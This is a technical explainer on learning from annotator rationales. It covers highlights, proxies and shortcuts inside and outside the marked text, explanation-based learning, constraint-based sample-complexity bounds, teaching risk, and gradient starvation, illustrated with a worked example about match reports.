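# Training on human rationales when the model lacks the concept they cite

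## What a rationale is, and what it means for a model to lack a concept

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples that people have labelled, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The label on a review of several hundred words carries only one bit of information, and many properties of the text could account for it, such as the adjectives, the length, the director's name or a quirk of formatting. A feature is any property that a model can compute from its input. The label alone doesn't distinguish the features that make a review positive from those that merely turn up in positive reviews.

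A rationale is a person's stated reason for a label, supplied with the training example. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed that annotators, the people who label the data, also indicate why they chose each label. The aim was to help the learner work out which of many features was responsible for the answer, a problem the paper calls credit assignment, so that it could learn from fewer examples.

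Rationales come in two main forms. A highlight marks part of the input as relevant (or, in some methods, as irrelevant). A written rationale gives the reason in free text and may bring in facts missing from the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of such explanations, shows both forms for one pair of sentences. In the premise, a white race dog runs on a track, while in the hypothesis it runs around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". A highlight would mark words such as "track" and "yard". The written rationale is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

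In *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, Donahue and Grauman asked people labeling images to draw a polygon around whatever had most influenced their choice of label, such as the sink in a photograph of a kitchen. They also let annotators pick from a list of named visual attributes, because some properties belong to the whole image and a polygon can't mark them.

### What annotators mark

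The instructions annotators receive for highlighting text vary a good deal. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) reproduces many of them. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film, and added that annotators need not go out of their way to mark everything. For another sentiment dataset, Sen and colleagues asked for "ALL words that reflect this sentiment". Unmarked words may therefore still be evidence in Zaidan's data but should not be in Sen's, which matters to any training method that treats unmarked words as irrelevant.

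Instructions for selecting rationales varied by task. Annotators for FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, had to judge whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe or reject the claim. For scientific claims, Wadden and colleagues required minimal sets, with no sentence that could be removed without loss. For a dataset of Wikipedia comments, 40 undergraduates highlighted personal attacks. A harmless comment gave them nothing to highlight, because the reason for the label "no attack" is the absence of any attack. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that highlights cover an average of 35% of the words in comments with an attack and under 5% in the rest.

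The dog on the track comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset built on some 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Crowd workers first highlighted the words they thought essential, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. They had to highlight words in both sentences for contradictions and could highlight words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs.

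People given the same instructions still mark different amounts. The four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues compared averaged between 5 and 11 passages per review, although at least three quarters of each annotator's passages overlapped with somebody else's. For three of the four, marking passages roughly doubled the time a review took. Annotators also sometimes marked the same words for opposite reasons. Four passages that one annotator had marked as grounds for a positive label overlapped with passages that another had marked as grounds for a (mistaken) negative one. One of them begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Tan similarly objects to calling highlights explanations, because they are evidence but leave out how the evidence leads to the label.

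To train on a highlight, researchers turn it into a mask with a 0 or a 1 for each input element. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) uses 1 to mean relevant. It also makes masks from written rationales, by giving a 1 to every word of the sentence pair that occurs in the rationale, apart from stop words such as "the". In the example of the dog, "track" and "yard" get a 1. Both occurrences of "race" also get a 1, although in the sentence pair the word describes the dog. The mask has no entry for the deciding fact, that race tracks are not usually in yards.

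### The intended concept and its rivals

The intended concept is the property of the input that the person had in mind when giving the rationale. In the dog example, it is something like "these two places exclude each other". Tan cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued that people's reports on their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. The property an annotator cites may therefore not be the one that determined their judgement, but it is still the one that rationale training is meant to teach.

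A model can match the training labels without the intended concept by using another feature, and it matters whether that feature lies outside or inside the highlight. An outside shortcut is a feature outside the highlight that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words in the headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". An annotator who highlighted the substance of the messages would leave these words unmarked.

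The highlighted text contains a proxy, a feature that the model can represent and that correlates with the intended concept but is not the same thing. In the sentence pairs that underlie e-SNLI, the words "friends" and "old" appear very often in neutral hypotheses, and "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory ones. A model that never sees the premise gets 67% of the three-way labels right. If a premise describes two men and the hypothesis calls them friends, the annotator, who is allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis, highlights "friends" to mean that the premise does not settle whether they are. But the word predicts "neutral" whatever the premise is, so a model could rely on the highlighted word without ever comparing the two sentences.

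### When the program had to supply the explanation

Learning from explanations is older than annotator rationales, and a missing concept was harder to overlook in the earlier work. In explanation-based learning, a line of research from the 1980s, the program itself had to explain with a logical proof why an example belonged to a concept. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) gave the program a definition of the concept, one example, a domain theory (a set of rules and facts about the subject) and a requirement that the learned rule use only terms that are easy to check.

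In one of their illustrations the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition it is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The example is a red box, of volume 1 and density 0.1, on a blue end table. According to the domain theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 unless something else is known. So the box weighs 0.1, which is less than 5, and the stack is safe. The program then works back through the proof and keeps only the conditions that the proof needs:

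$$\text{volume}(x)\cdot\text{density}(x) < 5 \ \text{ and } \ y \text{ is an end table} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it is safe to stack } x \text{ on } y.$$

The result leaves out the colours because no step used them. Like a highlight, it separates relevant features from irrelevant ones, but it also includes the reason for the separation.

Without the rule that links weight to volume and density, the program cannot prove that the box is lighter, so it learns nothing from the example. Mitchell and colleagues called this the incomplete theory problem, and thought it unrealistic to expect a sufficient theory for most real tasks. For example, no available economic theory could prove why a given stock doubled in a year. Some programs could add new terms to their own vocabulary by combining terms they already had. One such program, STABB, defined the odd integers as the numbers that yield an integer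 when one subtracts 1 and divides by 2.

A proof could succeed even when the theory lacked a relevant concept. *Explanation-Based Learning* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986) considers a theory in which a light object with a handle is liftable, and a stable, liftable, open vessel is a cup. A small pail with a suitcase handle meets this definition, although the hand lifting it would get in the way of drinking. The theory did not represent that conflict, so the proof still went through. The paper also discusses hints from a teacher, such as "try tungsten" for a program looking for a way to turn electricity into light. The hint would greatly narrow the search, but the program would still have to complete the explanation from its own knowledge of physics.

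A highlight is a hint of this sort, given to a learner that has no proof to complete. A statistical learner looks for the function that best fits its training data among those it can represent, even if the intended concept is not one of them. The error may well fall, and no step indicates that a predicate is missing. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) models the annotator as someone who knows the true values of the learner's own parameters and chooses rationales accordingly. This assumes that some setting of those parameters corresponds to what the annotator has in mind.

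### Four ways to lack a concept

A concept is representable if the model's architecture and features allow the model to compute it. A model can "lack" a concept in four senses, and how likely rationales are to help depends on which one applies.

In the plainest case, no function in the model's class computes the concept. The film-review classifier of Zaidan and colleagues reduced each review to 17,744 zeros and ones, which recorded whether each word or punctuation mark occurred, and then added up one weight for each that did. Word order is gone from such an input: "the acting is good but the plot is bad" and "the plot is good but the acting is bad" become the same list. Negation is beyond it too. Suppose the model should score "good" and "not bad" above zero, and "bad" and "not good" below. Write $b$ for the constant term and $g$, $d$, $n$ for the weights of "good", "bad" and "not". Then

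$$b+g>0,\quad b+n+d>0,\quad b+d<0,\quad b+n+g<0.$$

The first two inequalities add up to $2b+n+g+d>0$, and the last two to $2b+n+g+d<0$, so no weights satisfy all four, however many annotators highlight "not bad". Zaidan and colleagues noted that classifying the reviews seemed to require discourse-level features. Rationales still raised their classifier's accuracy through contrast examples (copies of a review without the highlighted passage), so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned the concept the annotator had in mind.

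The class can also contain the concept while the model's present features do not encode it. In their work with named attributes, Donahue and Grauman first trained a separate detector for each attribute on other images, and the final classifier received only the detectors' outputs. In one of their illustrations, a figure skater's form is good because her toes are pointed. Without a detector for pointed toes, none of the classifier's inputs would correspond to the judge's reason, even if such a detector would be easy to train. The same can happen in a neural network whose lower layers stay fixed during training. The model still lacks the concept in the strict sense, since it cannot compute it as it stands, but new features would fix this, whereas the linear review classifier needs a different kind of input or a different kind of function.

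A model can also encode a concept only faintly. For example, a language model's internal activations might shift by ±0.05 between sarcastic and sincere reviews, and by ±1 between reviews with and without words of praise. Many methods for training a classifier on those activations, including that of Zaidan and colleagues, add a penalty of half the squared weight. The classifier needs a weight of 20 to get a score of 1 from the sarcasm signal, which adds a penalty of 200. It needs a weight of only 1 to get the same score from the words of praise, which adds a penalty of 0.5. Unless the training data include many reviews in which the two signals disagree, the classifier will rely on the words of praise, and from the outside it will look like a model that doesn't encode sarcasm at all. More data or a weaker penalty might bring out the faint signal, but neither could do the same for negation in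 the linear classifier.

Lastly, a model may encode the concept clearly but not use it. The classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" is probably an example, since a model that can use the words in a header can also use the words in the message below it. Rationales are most likely to help in this case, because the right feature is already available and a highlight on the message only has to shift weight away from the header.

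Behaviour alone often doesn't show which of these situations applies. Carton and colleagues describe a premise in which a man "sits" on a couch and a hypothesis in which he is "laying" on it. The annotator highlighted the two words that clash. The model's probability for its original answer fell by 0.998 when the input contained only the highlighted words, and by 0.999 when it contained everything else. Carton and colleagues think the highlight was sound but the model had not learned the expected rule, that sitting excludes lying down. But the model may have encoded the opposition weakly, or computed it only within whole sentences and gone wrong on the two words alone. Finding out requires looking inside the model, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained on its internal activations.

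## What a highlight rules out and what it leaves open

In all four of these situations the annotator can supply the same highlight, and it has the same direct effect on training. If training enforces the highlight completely, the output can depend only on the marked part of the input:

$$f(x)=g(x_{\text{marked}}).$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, $f$ is the function the model computes, and $g$ can be any function of the highlighted part that the model can represent. The equation rules out every $f$ that uses something outside the highlight, but it doesn't determine $g$.

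A highlight can rule out most of the functions a model could learn and still leave several open. If a model registers only whether each of ten words occurs in a review, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible inputs and $2^{1024}$ ways to sort them into positive and negative. If a highlight restricts the model to "not" and "good", it can distinguish only four inputs (both words, either one, neither), which leaves $2^4=16$ ways to sort them. These include "positive if 'good' occurs", "positive if 'good' occurs without 'not'" and "always positive". The labels are then needed to distinguish between these functions, and they can do so only for combinations that appear in training. If no training review contains "not" without "good", two of the functions will fit any consistent set of labels equally well.

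Real highlights leave the same gap. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained networks to distinguish indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks, which they describe as visually identical except for beak size. Their highlight is a small square over the beak. A birdwatcher would take it to mean "look at the size", but the square also contains the beak's colour, its angle and some background, and in a small set of photographs any of these might correlate with the species. People face the same problem when they try to infer a trained model's reasons, often from an attribution map, which estimates how much each input element contributed to a prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that such maps for bird classifiers usually mark the head or upper body whatever the species, so they don't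 show whether colour, texture or shape led to the decision.

The model can learn the intended $g$, then, only if it can represent $g$ and something rules out the rival functions. The data rule out a rival if they contain enough examples that it labels incorrectly. When several functions fit the data, which one the model learns depends on whatever makes training reach one before another, such as a penalty on large weights or a feature's availability (how easily the model extracts it from the input).

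In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built small images that two rules classified equally well. When they marked the pixels behind one rule as irrelevant, the network switched to the other, which was the only accurate rule left and one the network could represent. Tao and Shokri object that penalising a model for the wrong reasons does not, in general, teach it the right ones. They trained networks to tell whether a triangle points up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of the triangles, which point the same way. With 100 training images, networks trained on labels alone got 67% of the pentagons right, and networks with a penalty on irrelevant pixels got 61%. Tao and Shokri's own method, which pushes the network's internal features for the whole image towards its features for the highlighted part, reached 86%. They blame the penalty's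 poor result partly on a conflict between the two training objectives, so we can't tell from these figures which rule the penalised networks had learned, only that penalising wrong reasons did not reliably lead them to the right one.

The equation is also an idealisation. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) fitted a classifier to points in the plane, with the constraint that its output not depend on the vertical coordinate at any training point. The constraint held at those points, but the classifier's boundary curved between them, so moving a point up or down could still change its label. Masks can also leak. Deep in an image network, the features at one patch may already contain information from the rest of the picture, so hiding the other patches' features at that stage removes less information than blanking out their pixels would.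 *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) reports networks that, on chest X-rays, often narrowed the region they used to the left lung and could rely on such leakage for information from elsewhere in the image.

### Why many highlights add up to more than one

A single highlight restricts the model on only one input, and almost any function can satisfy that restriction. Several highlights are more informative because the same $g$ must fit all of them. Suppose an annotator reads match reports, labels each one by whether a team called the Reds won, and marks the clause "Reds easily beat Blues" in the first. The reason could be that the Reds come first, that the word "easily" occurs, or that the clause has four words. A second report with the clause "Reds beat Blues" and the same label counts against the last two. Unmarked text helps too. If another report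 mentions that the stadium easily held the crowd, and the annotator leaves that sentence unmarked, the word "easily" alone is probably not the reason.

Examples rule out rival functions quickly. A rule that agrees with the label 90% of the time has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of fitting ten independent examples without an error, and about a 0.5% chance of fitting fifty. But this only helps if the model can represent the intended function. If it can't, every candidate eventually makes a mistake, and training selects the proxy that makes the fewest. More highlights of the same kind then make that selection more certain.

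The model must also extend the highlights to inputs that nobody has marked. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* that this may be meaningless if the right constraint for one input is unrelated to the right constraint for the next. In their example, the background of a handwritten digit image should not affect the answer, but the background differs from image to image and no formula gives its location. But if a small neural network could approximate how badly a model breaks the constraint on each image, enough annotated images would let the learner generalise to new ones. Simpler constraints need fewer annotated examples.

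### A worked example: who won the match?

Suppose an archive contains 1,000 reports of matches between the Reds and the Blues, and the Reds won 500 of them. Every report contains either "Reds beat Blues" or "Blues beat Reds", sometimes with "easily" before the verb. The label is whether the Reds won. The annotator highlights the clause because the order of the names shows who won.

The newspaper favours the Reds. It uses "easily", a word that occurs only in the highlighted clause, for 450 of their 500 wins and 50 of their 500 defeats. Predicting a win whenever the word occurs is right 90% of the time. The word "celebrations" appears outside the highlight in reports of 475 of the wins and 25 of the defeats, so predicting from it is right 95% of the time. Among matches with the same result, the two words occur independently of each other. Word order is the intended concept, "easily" is a proxy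 inside the highlight, and "celebrations" is a shortcut outside it.

Suppose we now train a bag-of-words model, which registers the words that occur but not their order. "Reds", "beat" and "Blues" occur in every report, so they don't help predict the result, and we assume that only "celebrations" and "easily" do. Trained on labels alone, the model relies on "celebrations" and scores 95%. Combining the two words would not improve on this, because when they disagree, the odds favour "celebrations" by 19 to 9. If training strictly limits the model to the highlight, "easily" is the only informative word left, and the model scores 90%.

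On reports from the same newspaper, then, the highlight lowers the model's accuracy by five percentage points. Suppose a second test uses a newspaper that mentions celebrations equally often whoever wins. The model trained on labels alone drops to 50%, while the model held to the highlight still scores 90%. The highlight has removed the celebration shortcut, but it has not taught the model to read the clause. This test alone would suggest that it had. In a third test, where the newspaper also uses "easily" equally often for both teams, both models score 50%. A model that has learned word order scores 100% in all three tests.

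If the archive never uses "easily", every highlighted clause consists of the same three words, and a bag-of-words model restricted to the highlight can't do better than 50%. Many methods instead add a penalty to the training loss for using words outside the highlight, and the model may keep using "celebrations" despite the penalty.

A model that can represent order might not need the highlight. If it were trained on all 1,000 reports with a method that finds the rule with the fewest errors, it would learn order from the labels, since "celebrations" gets 50 reports wrong and order gets none wrong. With only ten reports, there is a 60% chance that "celebrations" fits every label, in which case the labels alone could not distinguish it from order. The highlight would rule out "celebrations", but "easily" would still have a 35% chance of fitting all ten labels.

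The table gives the scores under strict enforcement.

| | The clause contains a proxy ("easily") | The clause contains no proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can represent word order** | 100% if it learns order. If it relies on "easily" instead, 90%, then 50% once the word stops predicting | 100%, because order is the only predictive feature left |
| **The model cannot represent word order** | 90%, then 50% once "easily" stops predicting | 50% from the start |

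Anyone would notice the failure in the bottom right cell, but the one in the bottom left is harder to catch because a score of 90% on a test without "celebrations" looks like success.

### When a constraint saves labels

Rationales cost annotators time, and part of the case for them is that a learner with rationales needs fewer labels. Pukdee and colleagues worked out when this holds. They treat the rationale as a constraint and define an explanation loss $\phi(h,x)$, which is zero if the model $h$ meets the constraint at the input $x$ and cannot be negative. For a highlight, it could measure how strongly the output responds to unmarked elements. Write $\phi(h,\mathcal D)$ for the average of this loss over the distribution $\mathcal D$ that the inputs come from. The constraint shrinks the class $\mathcal H$ of all available models to those whose average loss stays within a tolerance $\tau$:

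$$\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau}=\{h\in\mathcal H:\phi(h,\mathcal D)\le\tau\}.$$

A smaller class of models helps because a very flexible one can fit a small training set by luck. The usual measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity $R_n$, which is how well, on average, the best model in the class can match labels assigned to $n$ examples by coin toss.

Suppose that the learner has $n$ labelled examples and $k$ examples with explanations, all drawn independently from the same distribution. Among the models whose average explanation loss on the $k$ examples is at most $\tau$, it picks the model $\hat h$ with the fewest training errors. Let $e(t)$ be the error of the best model in $\mathcal H_{\phi,t}$, the class with tolerance $t$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

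$$\text{err}(\hat h)\le e(\tau-\varepsilon_k)+2R_n(\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau+\varepsilon_k})+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the sum of $2R_k(\mathcal G)$ and $\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2k)}$. The first term refers to a slightly tighter version of the constraint than the one the learner had to meet. The margin $\varepsilon_k$ allows for the fact that the learner has checked the constraint on only $k$ examples, and $\mathcal G$ is the set of explanation losses that the models in $\mathcal H$ can produce. Without a constraint, the first two terms would be $\text{err}(h^*)+2R_n(\mathcal H)$, where $h^*$ is the best model in the whole class. A constraint therefore lowers the complexity term and may raise the term for the best available error. It improves the guarantee only if the first effect outweighs the second.

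In the match reports, holding the bag-of-words model to the clause raises the best available error from 0.05 to 0.10, or to 0.50 if there is no proxy. With few labels, the benefit of lower complexity may outweigh the five-point increase in error. As $n$ grows, both complexity terms shrink towards zero and so does that benefit, but the five-point increase remains. Pukdee and colleagues therefore expect constraints to help most when labels are scarce. The theorem also applies only to error on the training distribution. It gives no guarantee for the newspaper that mentions celebrations after every match, although robustness to such changes is a large part of why people use highlights.

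Whether any available model can satisfy a constraint depends on the constraint. A model with a constant output always satisfies "ignore everything unmarked", so the restricted class is not empty. It may still contain nothing useful, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that too small a $\tau$ can leave no good classifier. No bag-of-words model can satisfy a more demanding constraint such as "change the answer when the two names change places". For a small enough $\tau$ the class is then empty, and the theorem has nothing to compare the learner with. Raising $\tau$ readmits the models that come closest to satisfying the constraint according to $\phi$, and the "easily" model may be among them. Many methods just add the explanation loss to the label loss, in which case training produces a compromise without showing that the constraint was impossible.

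The tolerance $\tau$ cannot be arbitrarily small. For 150 explained examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the square root in $\varepsilon_k$ is already 0.12. If $\tau$ is below that, $\tau-\varepsilon_k$ is negative and no model qualifies for the comparison. Pukdee and colleagues prove a separate bound for $\tau=0$, but it assumes that some model in the class makes no errors and satisfies the constraint perfectly.

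For linear models they calculate the saving explicitly. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the weight vector has length at most $B$, and the constraint requires it to lie within an angle $\tau$ of some target vector. The standard bound on the complexity, $B/\sqrt n$, becomes

$$R_n(\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau})\le\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\left(p\sin\tau+\frac{1-p}{2}\right),\qquad p=\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

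where erf is the standard error function. With $d=1{,}000$ and an angle of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the bracket comes to roughly 0.10. Complexity falls with the square root of $n$, so the learner reaches the same bound with a hundredth of the labels.

A constraint of this kind gives the learner much more information than a highlight does, because it nearly fixes the weights. Suppose instead that a highlight marks the same 10 of the 1,000 elements in every example. The weight vector must then lie in those ten dimensions but can point anywhere within them. A similar calculation multiplies $B/\sqrt n$ by $\sqrt{10/1000}=0.1$, which is as large a reduction as the constraint gives. However, the factor would be 0.1 for any ten elements, even ten picked at random, because the complexity term does not depend on whether the intended concept is still in the class. Only the term for the best available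 error depends on that, and a good proxy can keep this error low even when the concept is missing, as the "easily" model shows.

Pukdee and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, whose output weights have absolute values adding up to at most $B$. They require the input gradient (the derivative of the output with respect to each input element) to stay within $\tau$ of a target network's almost everywhere. Their bound improves on the standard one only if $\tau<2B/3m$, that is, if $\tau$ is less than two thirds of the largest average absolute output weight allowed.

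Their experiments mostly agree with the theory, and the gains were clearest where labels were few. But in the synthetic experiments they drew the target function from the learner's own class. In tests on YouTube and Yelp comments, they took the explanations from simple heuristics, such as checking for the word "delicious", and expressed them along two of the input features. The experiments therefore support the claim about saving labels, but they don't test a learner that lacks the concept.

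### Naming a feature instead of a place

Feedback that only locates a problem is less useful than feedback that also supplies the answer. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) analyses a learner searching for a hidden sequence of symbols. If the sequence is a four-digit code and the learner is told only whether the whole guess was right, it may have to try all 10,000 codes. If the feedback identifies the first wrong digit, the learner can work on one position at a time, but it still has to try up to ten digits there. If the feedback also gives the correct digit, the difficulty no longer depends on how many digits are possible at each position. A highlight is like feedback that identifies the wrong digit without giving the correct one. A model that lacks the concept is like a learner that doesn't have the correct digit among those it is trying.

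*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a teacher who names the feature itself. The learner labels a new example and cites an earlier example with that label as its reason. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and a feature that is true of the new example but false of the cited one. For instance, if the learner calls a horse a zebra and cites an earlier zebra, the teacher replies that this animal is a horse and, unlike the zebra, has no stripes. Bar Oz and colleagues construct a problem on which a learner given only labels can make unlimited mistakes in the worst case, while a learner also given features makes at most one.

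This result assumes that the teacher chooses from a given set of yes-or-no features and that teacher and learner mean the same thing by each one. If the teacher cites stripes, for example, the learner must be able to check for them. The guarantees also weaken if the teacher sometimes departs from the agreed behaviour. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some problems no algorithm can then bring its average number of excess mistakes down to zero, however long it runs.

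### When teacher and learner have different features

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) drops the assumption that the teacher and learner share features. Its learner copies demonstrations instead of learning from labels, but faces the same difficulty. The teacher's reward in state $s$ is a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=\langle w^*,\psi(s)\rangle$, where $\psi(s)$ lists the features and the weight vector $w^*$ has length 1. The learner has access only to $A\psi(s)$, where the matrix $A$ might, for example, keep some features and drop others.

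The *teaching risk* measures how much of the reward lies in what $A$ discards:

$$\rho(A;w^*)=\max_{Av=0,\ \|v\|\le1}\langle w^*,v\rangle .$$

The maximum runs over directions $v$ that don't change the learner's features. The risk is 0 if the reward doesn't change along any of these directions, and 1 if the reward depends only on them.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells whose rewards are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher demonstrates the best behaviour, which is to go right and then move back and forth between the last two cells. Going left and moving between the first two cells would match the demonstration just as well, because both behaviours pass through the middle equally often, so the learner may end up in the worst cells. All of the reward lies in features that the learner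 lacks, so the teaching risk is 1. Adding a feature for the rightmost cell would lower it to 0.77, and adding one for the leftmost cell as well would lower it to 0.45.

To bound the loss, let $\mu(\pi)$ be the total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) collects on average, with later steps counting for less. If the learner's policy $\pi^L$ matches the teacher's policy $\pi^T$ to within $\varepsilon$ in the learner's own features, then

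$$|\langle w^*,\mu(\pi^T)-\mu(\pi^L)\rangle|<\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\rho(A;w^*)\cdot\text{diam}\,\mu(\Pi).$$

The left-hand side is the difference in true reward. On the right, $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any direction perpendicular to those it discards, and $\text{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$ is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. Better imitation reduces $\varepsilon$ and thus the first term, but it has no effect on the second, which depends on the features the learner has. Haug and colleagues also prove, under a smoothness condition, that if the risk is above zero, the teacher's best policy is suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express. Demonstrating that policy may then be the wrong choice. In the row-of-cells example, the teacher can guarantee a better worst case by moving back and forth between the third and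 fourth cells.

The bound assumes that reward is linear in the features, and it describes the worst case, which may be much worse than the typical one. In simulations on larger grids, Haug and colleagues found that learners often performed well despite a fairly high teaching risk, and they call the bound overly conservative. The match reports suggest one way this can happen. If the true score depends only on word order, a bag-of-words model has the maximum teaching risk of 1, yet it gets 90% of the labels right as long as "easily" stays correlated with victory. Teaching risk depends only on $A$ and $w^*$, so it doesn't measure that correlation or the danger that it will end.

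Haug and colleagues lower the risk by letting the teacher add features, which for a self-driving car might mean installing another sensor. The teacher can choose only from a fixed list, because otherwise the true reward would be the only feature it needed to add. At each step, it adds the feature that lowers the risk most. In their simulations, this worked considerably better than adding features at random. *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (2016) adds the restriction that the teacher can define "tall and heavy" only after the learner has both "tall" and "heavy".

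## Which of the remaining features the model learns

A model that uses only the highlighted part of its input can usually still fit the labels in several ways, and which one it learns isn't random. For example, after researchers further trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to decide whether one sentence entails another, it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two share all their words. A highlight would not have helped, since the shared words are also the ones that determine the answer. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) points out that BERT relied on word overlap even though a better feature was available, namely who did what to whom. Probes could recover this feature from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, and the data favoured it, since 10% of the training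 pairs with this kind of overlap had a label other than "entailment".

### Predictivity and availability

Predictivity is how often a feature agrees with the label in the training data. If only predictivity mattered, BERT would have used the grammar. Availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature, also matters, and it varies by network and by feature even before training.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested which features image networks learn when two predict the label equally well, using images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In untrained networks, probes recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. The networks were then trained on images in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. Afterwards, the probes recovered colour almost without error but shape much less well, at some layers worse than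 before training. When shape and texture were the two predictive features, the probes recovered shape better than texture, so the order matched that in the untrained networks.

A model can also rely more on an available feature than on a more predictive one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could compute. The hard feature was an exclusive-or of bits in the other half, so no single bit of it correlated with the label. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the easy one only 80%, but the network relied more on the easy one.

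To vary the two quantities independently, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated each example from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, so its sign predicts the label, and a larger $\mu$ makes it more predictive. The network receives

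$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The scales $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability. They have no bearing on the best possible classifier, which depends only on the hidden numbers, so any effect they have is a bias of the model.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut's scale was 64 times larger, it had more influence than it should even though it was right 85% of the time and the other feature 90%. Adding layers increased the bias. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, an image network also relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this is why networks often classify by the background, which fills more of the picture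 than the object does.

They also analysed a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. In their approximation, such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$. Predictivities of 85% and 90% correspond to $\mu=1.04$ and $\mu=1.28$, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is about 24% larger. The derivation assumes very little spread within each class and replaces the network's kernel with a polynomial, so the result is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. By the same analysis, scale makes no difference in a linear network.

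A feature's availability and its correlation with the true label are harder to separate outside synthetic data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut correlated with the label and found that the shortcut's availability rose with the correlation.

### Why an easy feature leaves little error for a hard one

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps and moves each weight in proportion to how much the move would reduce the loss. Suppose a model computes a score $f=w_sx_s+w_cx_c$ from a proxy $x_s$ and the intended concept $x_c$, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Both features have the same sign as the label in every example, but the proxy takes the values ±10 and the concept only ±1. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each step adds

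$$\Delta w_s=10\,\eta r,\qquad \Delta w_c=\eta r,\qquad r=\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. With both weights at zero, $r$ is 0.5. The proxy's weight grows ten times as fast as the concept's, and its input is also ten times as large, so its contribution to the score grows a hundred times as fast. When the score reaches 5 on a positive example, 4.95 of it comes from the proxy and 0.05 from the concept. By then $r$ has fallen to 0.0067, and the next step moves the concept's weight only 1/75 as far as the first step did. The concept's weight almost stops growing because the model already gets the examples right, which leaves little error to drive further learning.

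This is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define it more generally in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in networks wide enough to behave like linear functions of their parameters.

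They also show it with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimiser all failed to bring the curve back. A penalty on the square of the score did bring it back, because it keeps the score from growing so large that the error vanishes. This penalty would not help in the numerical example above, because the two weights keep growing in the ratio of 10 to 1 as long as the proxy and the concept agree on every example.

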